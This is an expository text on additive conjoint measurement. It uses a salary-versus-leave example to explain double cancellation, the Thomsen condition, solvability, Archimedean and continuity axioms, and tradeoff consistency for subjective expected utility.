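When we add the two equations, v₁(c) and v₂(z) cancel, which leaves v₁(a) + v₂(x) = v₁(b) + v₂(y). In the table of scores, (36, 20) ties with (16, 40), and (16, 30) ties with (25, 20), so the condition requires (36, 30) to tie with (25, 40). The second person violates it.

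Luce and Tukey used a stronger condition, double cancellation, which has weak preferences in place of ties:

if (a, z) ≽ (c, y) and (c, x) ≽ (b, z), then (a, x) ≽ (b, y).

The same addition, with ≥ in place of the equals signs, proves that double cancellation is necessary. Double cancellation is also easier to test, because an experimenter does not have to find exact ties. Johnston thinks it not unreasonable to expect real data to satisfy the condition, and compares it to transitivity, since one level of each attribute drops out of two comparisons just as one option does in transitivity. But the second person's preferences are transitive and easy to understand, and they still violate double cancellation, so accepting transitivity does not commit anyone to accepting double cancellation.

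Johnston also describes how to test the grid with sounds. A listener hears pure tones from a console with one dial for frequency and one for intensity. The experimenter finds settings F₀, F₁, F₂, … and I₀, I₁, I₂, … that raise loudness by matching steps. If the contributions of frequency and intensity add, all tones with the same total number of steps must sound equally loud, for example (F₀, I₃), (F₁, I₂), (F₂, I₁) and (F₃, I₀).

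Additivity has many other consequences of this kind, and Narens (1974), in *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability*, proves a general version. If every level of each attribute appears as often on the left as on the right in a finite list of ties and strict preferences, the values on the two sides have the same total, so none of the preferences can be strict. Double cancellation concerns lists of three comparisons. With solvability and the Archimedean axiom, the conditions for longer lists follow from the shorter ones, but this can fail when the attributes have only a few levels.

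### Two sets of axioms

Luce and Tukey's 1964 theorem has four axioms: a weak order, unrestricted solvability, double cancellation and an Archimedean axiom. Independence follows from these, so it is not listed separately. Suppose (a, z) ≽ (b, z), and let x be any other amount of leave. By solvability, there is a salary c with (c, x) ∼ (b, z). Then (a, z) ≽ (c, x) and (c, x) ≽ (b, z), so double cancellation gives (a, x) ≽ (b, x).

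Unrestricted solvability is the least realistic of the four. Johnston shows that it leads to an attribute without limits. In the salary example, a £16,000 job needs 30 days of leave to match a £25,000 job with 20. It needs 40 days to match a £25,000 job with 30, and each further round adds another 10. After 35 rounds, it would need 370 days of leave a year.

Krantz and his co-authors avoided this in 1971 with a different list:

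1. The relation ≽ is a weak order on pairs.
2. Each attribute is independent of the other.
3. The Thomsen condition holds.
4. Restricted solvability holds for each attribute.
5. Every strictly bounded standard sequence on either attribute is finite.
6. Each attribute makes a difference to some comparison.

The fourth and sixth axioms are structural, and the other four are necessary. Restricted solvability is enough to extend a sequence of salaries as far as possible. Suppose we have reached £49,000 and the highest salary is £70,000. A salary of £49,000 with 20 days of leave is worse than £49,000 with 30 days, and £70,000 with 20 days is better. Some salary in between, with 20 days, must therefore be exactly as good as £49,000 with 30 days, and here it is £64,000. The next salary in the sequence would be £81,000, which is above the maximum, so the sequence stops at £64,000, less than one step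 below the highest salary.

The Archimedean axiom ensures that the marks cannot go on for ever below some available salary. In the example, six steps take us from £16,000 to £100,000. Narens states the axiom in a form that does not require equal steps. Let q be a better amount of leave than p, and let a₁, a₂, a₃, … be salaries such that (aₖ₊₁, p) ≽ (aₖ, q) for every k. Each rise in salary then makes up for at least the loss from q to p, so in any additive representation

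v₁(aₖ₊₁) − v₁(aₖ) ≥ v₂(q) − v₂(p) > 0.

As with equal steps, no salary can then be better than all of the aₖ.

### How trade-offs define addition

We still have to show that the numbers from all possible gauges are consistent with each other. Krantz found an elegant way to do this in 1964, which Johnston summarises. Krantz used the ties to define a way of joining jobs, which reduced the problem to counting copies of rods.

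Choose a base job, say £16,000 with 20 days. To join jobs X and Y, we first convert all of X's advantage over the base into salary, by finding the salary s(X) for which (s(X), 20) ∼ X. Then we convert all of Y's advantage into leave, by finding the amount d(Y) for which (16, d(Y)) ∼ Y. The joined job has both:

X ∘ Y = (s(X), d(Y)).

For example, let X be £25,000 with 30 days, and let Y be £25,000 with 20 days. X is as good as £36,000 with 20 days, and Y is as good as £16,000 with 30 days, so X ∘ Y is £36,000 with 30 days. X is two units better than the base, Y is one unit better, and X ∘ Y is three units better. As with rods, we treat equally good jobs as the same.

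The Thomsen condition makes the order of joining irrelevant. By definition,

(s(X), 20) ∼ (16, d(X)) and (16, d(Y)) ∼ (s(Y), 20),

so the condition gives (s(X), d(Y)) ∼ (s(Y), d(X)), which means that X ∘ Y ∼ Y ∘ X. For the second person, whose grid does not close, joining the same jobs in the two orders gives £36,000 with 30 days and £25,000 with 40 days, which do not tie.

Hölder's theorem also needs associativity. This follows from applying the Thomsen condition to

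(s(X ∘ Y), 20) ∼ (s(Y), d(X)) and (s(Y), d(Z)) ∼ (s(Y ∘ Z), 20).

The result is (s(X ∘ Y), d(Z)) ∼ (s(Y ∘ Z), d(X)). The left side is (X ∘ Y) ∘ Z, and the right side is (Y ∘ Z) ∘ X, which ties with X ∘ (Y ∘ Z).

Independence makes the joining operation monotonic. If X ≽ Y, then s(X) is at least as good a salary as s(Y), and it remains so when we combine each with the leave d(Z). Solvability guarantees a job that makes up the difference between two others. If X is better than Y and both are better than the base, there is an amount of leave q with (s(Y), q) ∼ X, so joining (16, q) to Y gives a job exactly as good as X.

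Copies of a job X turn out to be steps in a standard sequence. Joining one more X to n copies of X gives

(s((n + 1)X), 20) ∼ (s(nX), d(X)),

and this is the question we asked about salaries, with 20 and d(X) days as the gauge. The Archimedean axiom for salaries therefore makes the number of copies finite.

Hölder's theorem now gives every job better than the base a positive number φ, with φ(X ∘ Y) = φ(X) + φ(Y). Under unrestricted solvability, every job worse than the base has an opposite, which brings us back to the base when we join the two, so we can give the worse job a negative number. Define

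v₁(a) = φ(a, 20) and v₂(p) = φ(16, p).

Joining (a, 20) and (16, p) gives (a, p), so φ(a, p) = v₁(a) + v₂(p), which is the additive representation.

When salary and leave have limited ranges, some joins do not exist. If salaries stop at £64,000, for instance, no job with 20 days of leave is as good as one with £64,000 and 30 days, so we cannot convert all of the second job's advantage into salary. This is the same problem as with the short workbench, and the version of Hölder's theorem for partial joins can deal with it. Eric Holman showed in 1971 how to carry out the reduction with restricted solvability.

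### A common unit and separate zeros

Any other pair of functions that represents the same preferences additively has the form

v₁′ = αv₁ + β₁ and v₂′ = αv₂ + β₂, with α > 0.

The unit α must be the same for both attributes because the step from £16,000 to £25,000 exactly makes up for ten days of leave, so we cannot double the value of one without doubling the value of the other. The zeros can be chosen separately because adding a constant to v₁ changes the value of every job by the same amount, so no comparison changes.

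We can therefore say that the rise from £16,000 to £36,000 is worth twice as much as the rise from 20 to 30 days. But we cannot say that a salary of £25,000 contributes more to a job's value than 30 days of leave does. With the original formula, the salary contributes 5 and the leave 3. If we subtract 4 from every salary value and 2 from every leave value, this salary and this leave contribute 1 each.

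As with lengths, we could multiply exponentials instead of adding, and the common unit would then become a common exponent. Luce discusses an example from physics, where the multiplicative form is the usual one. An object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its velocity. If we could only observe which of two objects has more kinetic energy, the trade-offs would give us scales for the contributions of mass and velocity. But we can also measure mass and velocity separately. We know that the two methods order masses and velocities consistently, but the axioms do not guarantee that they agree beyond that.

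Luce adds an axiom that connects the scales built from trade-offs with the ordinary ones. For kinetic energy, it implies, among other things, that quadrupling the mass has the same effect as doubling the velocity. He then proves that the trade-off scales are powers of the ordinary ones. Similarly, someone who trades salary against another attribute and also ranks improvements in salary directly has two scales of value for salary. Only a further assumption can ensure that equal steps on one are equal steps on the other.

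### Why a third attribute helps

With three or more attributes, we can derive the Thomsen condition from a stronger form of independence, which applies to pairs of attributes as well as to single ones. For example, if two combinations of salary and leave are equally good when both jobs have a short commute, they must still be equally good when both have a long commute. The argument below adapts one that Bouyssou and Marchant (2008) use for a related problem in *Additive conjoint measurement with ordered categories*.

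Suppose that the two ties in the condition hold, (a, z) ∼ (c, y) and (c, x) ∼ (b, z). Pick a commute t, and use solvability to find a commute u that makes up for the change in salary from a to c, so that a with t is as good as c with u. Then

(c, z, u) ∼ (a, z, t) ∼ (c, y, t).

The salary is c at both ends, so leave z with commute u must be as good as leave y with commute t. We can now make three replacements in a row:

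(a, x, t) ∼ (c, x, u) ∼ (b, z, u) ∼ (b, y, t).

The first step uses the choice of u, the second uses (c, x) ∼ (b, z), and the third uses the tie we just derived. The commute is t at both ends, so (a, x) ∼ (b, y), as the Thomsen condition requires.

A third attribute also makes violations easier to see. Suppose the person who values long holidays more on a higher salary loses one point for every ten minutes of commuting. Going from 30 to 40 days of leave adds one point on £16,000 and two points on £25,000. This person would therefore accept 15 more minutes of commuting for the extra leave on the higher salary but not on the lower one. Each attribute on its own still passes the independence test, since more pay, more leave and less commuting are always better. The pair of leave and commuting fails it, and two choices are enough to show this, whereas with only salary and leave we had to compare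 several jobs.

### Sorting instead of comparing

The person may not need to compare jobs with each other. Bouyssou and Marchant ask only whether each option is better than the status quo ("attractive"), worse ("unattractive") or equivalent to it ("neutral"). They look for functions v₁, …, vₙ whose sum is positive for attractive options, zero for neutral ones and negative for unattractive ones.

We need at least three attributes to build interval scales by sorting jobs into attractive and unattractive ones. With only two, a job would be attractive exactly when v₁(a) > −v₂(p), and applying the same increasing transformation to both sides would sort the jobs in the same way, so the scales would only be ordinal. With three, we can use one as the gauge and build equal steps on the other two.

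Return to the person who values a job at the square root of the salary plus a tenth of the days of leave, and suppose that ten minutes of commuting cost one unit. Their present job pays £36,000, with 30 days of leave and a 40-minute commute. We again use 20 and 30 days as the gauge, and ask each time what would make the new job neutral:

| Leave | Salary | Commute | What we ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
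| 20 days | £49,000 | 40 minutes | the salary |
| 30 days | £49,000 | 50 minutes | the commute |
| 20 days | £64,000 | 50 minutes | the salary |
| 30 days | £64,000 | 60 minutes | the commute |

One step up in salary compensates for each loss of ten days of leave, and restoring the leave compensates for one step up in commuting time. The salaries 36, 49 and 64 thousand are therefore equally spaced in value, and so are commutes of 40, 50 and 60 minutes. Bouyssou and Marchant call this a diagonal standard sequence because it runs along both attributes at once.

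We can place other salary levels by repeating an interval instead of shrinking the gauge. For example, a job with a £42,000 salary and a 40-minute commute is neutral if it offers about 25.2 days of leave. We then build a new sequence with 25.2 and 30 days as the gauge. Ten of its steps take us from £36,000 to about £117,000, which lies between the fourth and fifth marks of the original sequence (£100,000 and £121,000). The rise from £36,000 to £42,000 is therefore worth between 0.4 and 0.5 units. As in Hölder's method of counting, greater accuracy requires ever larger amounts, here of salary and commuting time.

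To prove that the scales exist, Bouyssou and Marchant set aside one attribute and use the sorting to rank combinations of the others. For example, if two jobs offer the same amount of leave but only the first is sorted as attractive, the first job's combination of salary and commute ranks higher. This ranking satisfies the axioms for ordinary comparisons. With three attributes, setting one aside leaves only two, so they need the Thomsen condition as a separate axiom, which they don't need with four or more.

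Sorting requires less from the person, but Bouyssou and Marchant's theorem makes strong assumptions. It must always be possible to make an option neutral by changing any one attribute, however good or bad the others are. They stress that this forces every vᵢ to be unbounded, although they replace the assumption with a weaker one in a companion paper. The neutral category must also be infinitely thin. If two salaries both make a job neutral with the same leave and commute, they must be interchangeable in every other job. Someone who calls a job neutral whenever it is roughly as good as their present one would violate this, and the sequence could then drift, as it can when a person builds it from differences too small to notice.

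## Replacing the Archimedean axiom by continuity

In place of the Archimedean and solvability axioms, Debreu's theorem on trade-offs assumes that preferences are continuous and that each attribute ranges over a connected set, such as an interval of real numbers. Together with the other axioms, these two assumptions imply that exact ties exist and that strictly bounded standard sequences are finite. Economists usually prefer this approach.

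### Continuous preferences on connected sets

Preferences are continuous if small enough changes to two options never reverse a strict preference between them. In terms of limits, if the jobs x₁, x₂, x₃, … approach a job x and each is at least as good as y, then x must also be at least as good as y, and the same must hold for "at most as good". The jobs at least as good as y therefore form a closed set (one that contains all its limits), and so do the jobs at most as good as y.

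A set is connected if we cannot divide it into two non-empty closed parts that do not overlap. Every interval of real numbers is connected. The rational numbers are not, because we can divide them into those below √3 and those above it. Since √3 is not rational, each part contains all its rational limits and is therefore closed in the rationals.

Debreu's 1960 paper *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 1983) relied on a theorem about curves in a plane. Put salary on the horizontal axis and leave on the vertical axis. Vertical lines join jobs with the same salary, horizontal lines join jobs with the same leave, and indifference curves join jobs that are equally good. If an additive representation exists, we can redraw the axes in units of v₁ and v₂ so that the indifference curves become parallel straight lines. Gerhard Thomsen and Wilhelm Blaschke had worked out that such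 a redrawing is possible exactly when certain hexagons close.

For the person who values a job at the square root of its salary in thousands plus a tenth of its days of leave, six jobs form a hexagon around (25, 30):

(36, 30), (36, 20), (25, 20), (16, 30), (16, 40), (25, 40).

Each job shares a salary, an amount of leave or an indifference curve with the next, and the last job ties with the first. For the person who values long holidays more on a higher salary, the hexagon does not close, because (25, 40) is better than (36, 30). This hexagon condition is a special case of the Thomsen condition, and Wakker's 1989 book *Additive Representations of Preferences* uses it in its central theorem.

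*The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) gives a version of the result for two attributes that both matter and range over connected sets. Preferences over them have a continuous additive representation exactly when they form a continuous weak order that satisfies independence and the Thomsen condition. With three or more attributes that matter, the stronger form of independence can again replace the Thomsen condition.

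### How continuity supplies ties

Continuity on a connected attribute implies restricted solvability. Suppose that £40,000 with 20 days of leave is better than some job Y, and £30,000 with 20 days is worse. With leave fixed at 20 days, some salaries from £30,000 to £40,000 give a job at least as good as Y, and some give a job at most as good. Continuity makes both groups closed, and by completeness every salary in the range belongs to at least one of them. Neither group is empty and the range is connected, so the groups must overlap. A salary in the overlap gives a job exactly as good as Y.

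### Why a bounded standard sequence ends

Let higher salaries always be better, and let q be a better amount of leave than p. A rising standard sequence of salaries satisfies

(aₖ₊₁, p) ∼ (aₖ, q) for every k.

Suppose the sequence never ends and some available salary b is higher than all its members. A rising sequence of real numbers that stays below b converges, so the aₖ approach some salary x\*, which belongs to the interval because it lies between a₀ and b. In the limit, the two sides of the tie become (x\*, p) and (x\*, q). These two jobs would have to tie, although they have the same salary and the second has better leave.

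To make this rigorous, we can take one limit at a time. Every aₖ₊₁ is below x\*, so

(aₖ, q) ∼ (aₖ₊₁, p) ≺ (x\*, p).

All the jobs (aₖ, q) are therefore at most as good as (x\*, p). By continuity, so is their limit (x\*, q). But independence implies (x\*, q) ≻ (x\*, p), a contradiction.

For example, suppose a sequence of salaries begins with £30,000, £35,000, £37,500 and £38,750, where each step halves the distance to £40,000 and makes up for losing the same ten days of leave. At a salary of £40,000, those ten days would have to be worth nothing.

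No contradiction arises if every salary below £40,000 is available but £40,000 is not. The value of a salary of s thousand pounds could then be −log₂(40 − s), which goes up by one at each step and has no upper limit. But then no available salary is better than every salary in the sequence, so the sequence is not strictly bounded.

The levels of an attribute do not have to be numbers. Köbberling and Wakker give a proof for any connected set, which we can adapt to two attributes as follows. Suppose again that the sequence never ends but some level is better than all its members. Put a level in the lower group if it is worse than some aₖ, and in the upper group if it is better than every aₖ. Take any level t in the upper group. Then, for every k,

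(t, q) ≻ (t, p) ≻ (aₖ₊₁, p) ∼ (aₖ, q),

so by solvability there is a level s with (s, q) ∼ (t, p). This level is one step below t, but it is still better than every aₖ. Levels close enough to t are better than s, so they belong to the upper group too. Similarly, if a level is worse than some aₖ, so are all levels close enough to it. Neither group therefore contains a limit of members of the other. Both groups are closed, which is impossible in a connected set.

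According to *Construction of Numerical Functions*, Hölder didn't need an Archimedean axiom because he assumed continuity in Richard Dedekind's sense. For rods, this means that if we divide them all into two classes, with every rod in the first shorter than every rod in the second, then either the first class has a longest rod or the second has a shortest.

Suppose that every multiple of a rod a is shorter than b. Let the first class contain every rod shorter than some multiple of a, and the second class all the others. The first class has no longest rod, because it contains all the multiples of a. The second has no shortest rod, because cutting a length a off any of its members leaves a shorter rod that is still longer than every multiple of a. This contradicts Dedekind's condition, so some multiple of a is at least as long as b.

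### Values from repeated midpoints

Now that we have the ties and the Archimedean property, we could finish by counting steps, as in the earlier proof for trade-offs. Connected attributes also allow another construction, because every improvement has a midpoint.

Let x₀ be £16,000 and x₁ be £36,000, with v₁(x₀) = 0 and v₁(x₁) = 1. Assume that there is enough leave on offer to make up for this difference in salary. (If not, we can start with two salaries that are closer together.) Fix p at 20 days. For each salary m from x₀ to x₁, let q(m) be the amount of leave for which

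(x₀, q(m)) ∼ (m, p).

As m rises, q(m) rises from p without jumps, since every amount of leave in the range matches some salary. At m = x₀, the job (m, q(m)) is just (x₀, p), which is worse than (x₁, p). At m = x₁, it is better than (x₁, p), because it has the same salary and more leave. Somewhere in between, it must tie with (x₁, p). At that salary, the rise from x₀ to m and the rise from m to x₁ make up for the same loss of leave, so m is the midpoint in value. For our person, m is £25,000 and q(m) is 30 days:

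(16, 30) ∼ (25, 20) and (25, 30) ∼ (36, 20).

We set v₁(£25,000) = ½. The Thomsen condition ensures that other gauges give the same midpoint.

Finding the midpoints of the two halves gives salaries with the values ¼ and ¾. All four quarters are equal in value, because if the quarters below £25,000 were larger than those above it, the lower half would be larger than the upper half, but the halves are equal. After n rounds of halving, we have a standard sequence of 2ⁿ equal steps, with a salary for every fraction of the form k/2ⁿ, called a dyadic fraction.

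To find the value of one particular salary, such as £30,000, we need only one new midpoint per round:

| Round | Interval to halve | Midpoint | Value of midpoint | Value of £30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £16,000 to £36,000 | £25,000 | 1/2 | between 1/2 and 1 |
| 2 | £25,000 to £36,000 | £30,250 | 3/4 | between 1/2 and 3/4 |
| 3 | £25,000 to £30,250 | £27,563 | 5/8 | between 5/8 and 3/4 |
| 4 | £27,563 to £30,250 | £28,891 | 11/16 | between 11/16 and 3/4 |
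| 5 | £28,891 to £30,250 | £29,566 | 23/32 | between 23/32 and 3/4 |

Each round halves the remaining range, so ten rounds are enough to find the value to within a thousandth. The exact value is (√30 − 4)/2, or about 0.739.

For this to work for every salary, the dyadic salaries must be order-dense. Suppose they are not, so that for some salaries a and b between x₀ and x₁, with a lower than b, no dyadic salary equals either or lies between them. Then in every round, a and b fall inside the same dyadic step, so the rise from a to b is smaller than that step. After n rounds, there are 2ⁿ dyadic steps between x₀ and x₁, so at least 2ⁿ steps equal to the rise from a to b also fit. This is true for every n, so a sequence of these smaller steps starting at x₀ never reaches x₁, which contradicts the Archimedean property.

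We can now define the value of every salary x between x₀ and x₁:

v₁(x) = the least upper bound of the dyadic fractions whose salaries are no higher than x.

If a is lower than b, the range from a to b contains two different dyadic salaries, because order-density applies to each half of that range. The value of a is at most the smaller of their two fractions, and the value of b is at least the larger, so v₁(a) < v₁(b). The function v₁ is also continuous, because it takes every dyadic value from 0 to 1 and a jump would skip some of them.

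This is the only possible assignment of values. The midpoints fix the values of all the dyadic salaries, and any function that preserves the order must give each remaining salary a value between those of the dyadic salaries below it and those of the dyadic salaries above it, which leaves only one real number. Further steps extend the scale to salaries outside the original range, and ties between salary and leave give the values of leave in the same unit.

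### Why order-density alone is not enough

Purely ordinal measurement of an uncountable set also relies on a countable order-dense subset. Georg Cantor proved the countable case in 1895. Garrett Birkhoff stated the general result in 1948 but gave an incomplete proof, and Debreu proved in 1954 that such a subset is sufficient. The last step is again to assign each remaining option a least upper bound as its value.

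The difference is in how the members of the subset get their numbers. Cantor's construction works much like the rule we applied to the three homes. We go through the items in a list, and an item that falls between two already numbered ones gets the average of their numbers.

Suppose that the list begins with £16,000, £36,000, £25,000 and £30,250, and that the first two get 0 and 1. The next two then get ½ and ¾, as in the midpoint construction. But if £30,250 comes before £25,000 in the list, £30,250 gets ½ and £25,000 gets ¼. The range for £30,000 is then ¼ to ½ instead of ½ to ¾. Both ranges are correct, but from either we learn only that £30,000 ranks between £25,000 and £30,250, so a narrower range would not mean a more accurate measurement. In the midpoint construction, £25,000 gets ½ because of two ties that the person reported, whatever the order of the questions.

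Continuity is easier to arrange on an ordinal scale. If an ordinal value function jumps, we can remove the gap by subtracting a constant from every value above it. On an interval scale, we can't do this because it would change the ratios of differences. But Wakker proves that when preferences are continuous and at least two connected attributes matter, every additive representation is continuous.

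To see why, suppose that the values of salary jump from 5 to 5.5, with nothing in between. If two amounts of leave differed in value by 0.2, we could pair the worse leave with a salary worth 5.5 and look for a salary that, paired with the better leave, ties with it. By solvability such a salary exists, but it would have to be worth 5.3, which lies in the gap. Two amounts of leave therefore cannot differ in value by any positive amount less than 0.5. The values of leave then have gaps too, and any one of these gaps divides the range of leave into two closed parts, which is impossible because the range is connected.

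Wakker wrote the paper after noticing that an earlier proof of his had taken this continuity for granted.

Debreu's 1960 theorem also required each attribute to be separable, which means some countable set of levels comes arbitrarily close to every level. For continuous preferences on a connected set, separability guarantees a countable order-dense subset. An additive representation doesn't need this assumption, because the midpoints already provide such a subset. For ranked differences, *On the notion of measurable utility* assumes that the set of options is connected and separable, but Wakker needs only connectedness to represent a continuous ranking that satisfies sign reversal and concatenation. Separability remains useful when only one attribute matters and there are no trade-offs to measure.

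### Which route is more general

For salaries and leave, it may make little difference which set of assumptions we use. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık, 2022) compares the assumptions for options that are lists of real numbers. If more of an attribute is never worse, and there is always another option ranked between any two of different rank, then restricted solvability and continuity are equivalent, except possibly at the edges of the range.

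Without the first of these conditions, solvability can be weaker than continuity. As an example of a function that is continuous in each variable separately but not in both together, Ghosh and colleagues use

f(x, y) = xy/(x² + y²), with f(0, 0) = 0.

If we rank pairs by f, restricted solvability holds, because f never jumps when we change only one of the two numbers. But the ranking is not continuous, because (0.1, 0.1), (0.01, 0.01) and so on all have the value ½, while their limit (0, 0) has the value 0.

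The algebraic route, through solvability and the Archimedean axiom, also covers sets that are not connected. Suppose both attributes take all rational values, which do not form a connected set, and options are ranked by the sum x + y. Solvability holds because we can offset a change in the second attribute from y to z by changing the first from x to x + y − z, which is also rational. The Archimedean axiom holds because every standard sequence has steps of a fixed size and so eventually passes any bound.

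Wakker shows that we cannot make the rational numbers connected by changing which sets count as closed if preferences are to remain continuous. A continuous real-valued function on a connected set takes every value between any two of its values, so it takes uncountably many values unless it is constant. There are only countably many rational numbers, so if they were connected, every such function on them would be constant.

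The example works because value is a sum of rational numbers. If salaries had to be a rational number of thousands of pounds, solvability would fail for the person who values salary by its square root. A job with 20 days would need a salary of 18 + 2√17 thousand pounds, which is irrational, to match a job with £17,000 and 30 days.

Köbberling and Wakker have another example in which the algebraic route succeeds but some midpoints are missing. Outcomes are numbers of the form i + j√2, where i and j are integers. Adding or subtracting two such numbers gives another, so the ties exist. But the midpoint between 0 and √2 is √2/2, which does not have this form, so the dyadic construction fails in the first round. Counting still works because the set contains steps as small as we like, such as √2 − 1 (about 0.41), its square 3 − 2√2 (about 0.17) and its cube 5√2 − 7 (about 0.07).

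The topological assumptions imply the algebraic ones, and Wakker's result on continuity shows that the algebraic approach then gives the same continuous representation. Debreu's theorem therefore follows from the algebraic theorem, which also covers cases that Debreu's does not. *Additive Representations of Preferences, A New Foundation of Decision Analysis* (1991) extends the main results of Wakker's 1989 book to the algebraic approach.

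Both routes usually make a structural assumption about every attribute. Gonzales shows in *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components* that solvability on two attributes can be enough under some further conditions, but the scale may then be less unique. Suppose someone prefers any job at home to any job abroad, whatever the salary and leave. Salary and leave still have interval scales with a common unit, but the difference in value between home and abroad can be any number greater than the whole range of the combined value of salary and leave. Gonzales describes this kind of uniqueness as between ordinal and cardinal.

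### What continuity adds to the other axioms

On its own, continuity is a technical assumption that no observation could refute, because for any finite list of preferences that forms a weak order, we can find continuous preferences that agree with it. Combined with other axioms, however, it can have observable consequences.

Wakker illustrates this with a person who ranks 27 options, with three levels on each of three attributes. Call the first two attributes salary and leave, and keep the third fixed. The person reports that

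- low salary with medium leave ties with medium salary with low leave,
- high salary with low leave ties with low salary with high leave,
- high salary with medium leave is better than medium salary with high leave.

These answers violate the Thomsen condition, so the three observations are enough to rule out an additive representation.

Yet the ranking of the 27 options is a weak order and satisfies independence for every combination of attributes. We saw earlier that this form of independence implies the Thomsen condition when a change in a third attribute can offset a change in salary. Here the third attribute matters so much that even the smallest observed change in it is too large to do so. If preferences were continuous on connected attributes, a suitable change would exist. Someone who is sure that the person's preferences are a weak order and satisfy independence must therefore conclude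 from a finite number of answers that they are not continuous.

Solvability has the same effect, so the algebraic route does not avoid the problem. But it divides what continuity assumes into two parts, solvability and the Archimedean axiom. Solvability can add observable consequences to the other axioms, while Köbberling and Wakker consider the Archimedean axiom practically harmless in this respect. They also argue that the main empirical meaning of continuity is the solvability it implies, and that assuming solvability directly is more natural.

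In 1988 G. Fuhrken and M. K. Richter made continuity purely technical by replacing independence with the full list of cancellation conditions. These conditions rule out cases like this one even without continuity. But the list is infinite, so no experiment could test all of it.

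## Equal steps in utility from choices under uncertainty

Salary and leave had separate value functions, and nothing required the two functions to resemble each other. For uncertain acts, we can treat the possible states of the world as the attributes and the outcomes as their levels. The same outcomes, such as sums of money, can then occur on every attribute. An additive representation gives an act with outcome xⱼ in state j the value

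V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ).

Subjective expected utility also requires each Vⱼ to equal the probability of state j times a single utility function U. Steps that are equal in one state must therefore be equal in every other state. Köbberling and Wakker express this requirement as a condition on preferences that closely follows the way experimenters measure utility.

### Standard sequences of outcomes

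Suppose that the utility of £x to a certain person is √x, and that they think rain tomorrow is exactly as probable as no rain. As before, we know neither of these facts. Write (x, y) for an act that pays £x if it rains and £y if it stays dry. We use £0 and £100 in the dry state as the gauge, and ask what amount x would make (x, 0) as good as (400, 100). The answer is £900, because

½√900 + ½√0 = 15 = ½√400 + ½√100.

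Using each answer in the next question gives

(900, 0) ∼ (400, 100),

(1600, 0) ∼ (900, 100),

(2500, 0) ∼ (1600, 100).

The amounts £400, £900, £1,600 and £2,500 have utilities of 20, 30, 40 and 50, so they form a standard sequence.

If the person thinks that rain has some other probability p, the amounts change but remain equally spaced in utility. Each tie now means that

p√xₖ₊₁ = p√xₖ + (1 − p)√100,

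so each step has the size

√xₖ₊₁ − √xₖ = 10(1 − p)/p,

which is the same for every k.

| Probability of rain | Step in utility | Sequence from £400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 20 | £400, £1,600, £3,600, £6,400 |
| 1/2 | 10 | £400, £900, £1,600, £2,500 |
| 2/3 | 5 | £400, £625, £900, £1,225 |

An experimenter who sees only the amounts can therefore treat them as equally spaced in utility without knowing which row applies. With lotteries, we needed the probabilities before we could measure any utilities.

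If there are more than two states, we keep the outcomes in the remaining states fixed throughout the sequence. The two states we use must be nonnull, meaning that changing the outcome in either one can affect the person's preferences.

### Tradeoff consistency

In the first two ties above, the same gauge offsets two different improvements. Getting £900 instead of £400 if it rains exactly makes up for getting £0 instead of £100 if it stays dry, and so does getting £1,600 instead of £900. Köbberling and Wakker write this as

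900, 400 ∼\* 1600, 900.

In general, let αⱼf be the act f with its outcome in state j replaced by α. Then αβ ∼\* γδ means that there are acts f and g and a nonnull state j such that

αⱼf ∼ βⱼg and γⱼf ∼ δⱼg.

Under subjective expected utility, each of these ties equates a difference in state j with the total difference between g and f in the other states:

pⱼ[U(α) − U(β)] = Σ pᵢ[U(gᵢ) − U(fᵢ)] = pⱼ[U(γ) − U(δ)],

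where the sum covers all states i other than j. Since pⱼ is positive, we can divide by it, which gives U(α) − U(β) = U(γ) − U(δ). The relation ∼\* is thus a derived strength of preference, like the one that salaries and holidays gave us, and it relies only on ordinary preferences between acts.

Tradeoff consistency requires that these derived comparisons never contradict each other. If αβ ∼\* γδ holds and we replace any one of the four outcomes with a better one, the relation must no longer hold.

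Someone who values money differently in different states violates this condition. Suppose that the two states are good health and illness, and that £x is worth √x to a person in good health and x/50 in illness. Writing the outcome in good health first, we find

(900, 0) ∼ (400, 500) and (1600, 0) ∼ (900, 500),

(0, 900) ∼ (100, 400) and (0, 1400) ∼ (100, 900).

In the top line, the improvement from £400 to £900 matches the improvement from £900 to £1,600, but in the bottom line it matches the improvement from £900 to £1,400. These preferences have an additive representation, so they pass every test we applied to salaries and leave, but no single utility function fits all four ties. The person is not obviously irrational, since money may well be more useful in illness. We could restore consistency by describing the outcomes more fully, for example as "£900 while ill", but then no outcome would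 occur in both states, so we would have nothing to compare between them.

Köbberling and Wakker (2004), in *A Simple Tool for … Savage's Subjective Expected Utility*, report an analogy between Savage's third postulate and tradeoff consistency that the psychologist Jonathan Baron pointed out to them. If someone would rather have wine than beer when an event happens, with water otherwise, the third postulate requires the same preference for every other nonnull event and every other drink in place of water. Tradeoff consistency extends this from the ranking of outcomes to the ranking of differences between them. It is a much stronger requirement, since the person in the illness example violates it even though they satisfy the third postulate by preferring more money to less in both states.

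### From consistent steps to expected utility

Köbberling and Wakker's theorem applies to acts with finitely many states and assumes solvability. Under this assumption, preferences follow subjective expected utility exactly when four conditions hold:

1. The relation ≽ is a weak order on acts.
2. An act whose outcome is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall (weak monotonicity).
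3. The Archimedean axiom holds for standard sequences of outcomes.
4. Tradeoff consistency holds.

If at least two states are nonnull, utility is an interval scale and the probabilities are unique.

To see how tradeoff consistency leads to this result, we can restate it as a rule under which three ties imply a fourth. For nonnull states i and j,

if αᵢf ∼ βᵢg, γᵢf ∼ δᵢg and αⱼx ∼ βⱼy, then γⱼx ∼ δⱼy.

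If α = β, γ = δ and f = g, the first two ties hold trivially, and the rule implies that two equally good acts with the same outcome in state j remain equally good when we change that shared outcome. This is independence restricted to ties. If i and j are the same state, the rule is closely related to the Thomsen condition. Together with the other axioms, the rule gives an additive representation.

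We still have to show that the functions Vⱼ are proportional. Let a₀, a₁, a₂, … be a standard sequence in state 1, and suppose some gauge offsets the step from a₀ to a₁ in state 2. By the rule, the same gauge offsets the step from a₁ to a₂ in state 2, and so on, so the sequence is also equally spaced for V₂. If we measure any two differences by counting finer and finer steps of this kind, the ratio of the counts is the same in both states. V₂ is therefore a positive multiple of V₁ plus a constant. Once we rescale the multiples for all the states to sum to 1, they are the person's probabilities.

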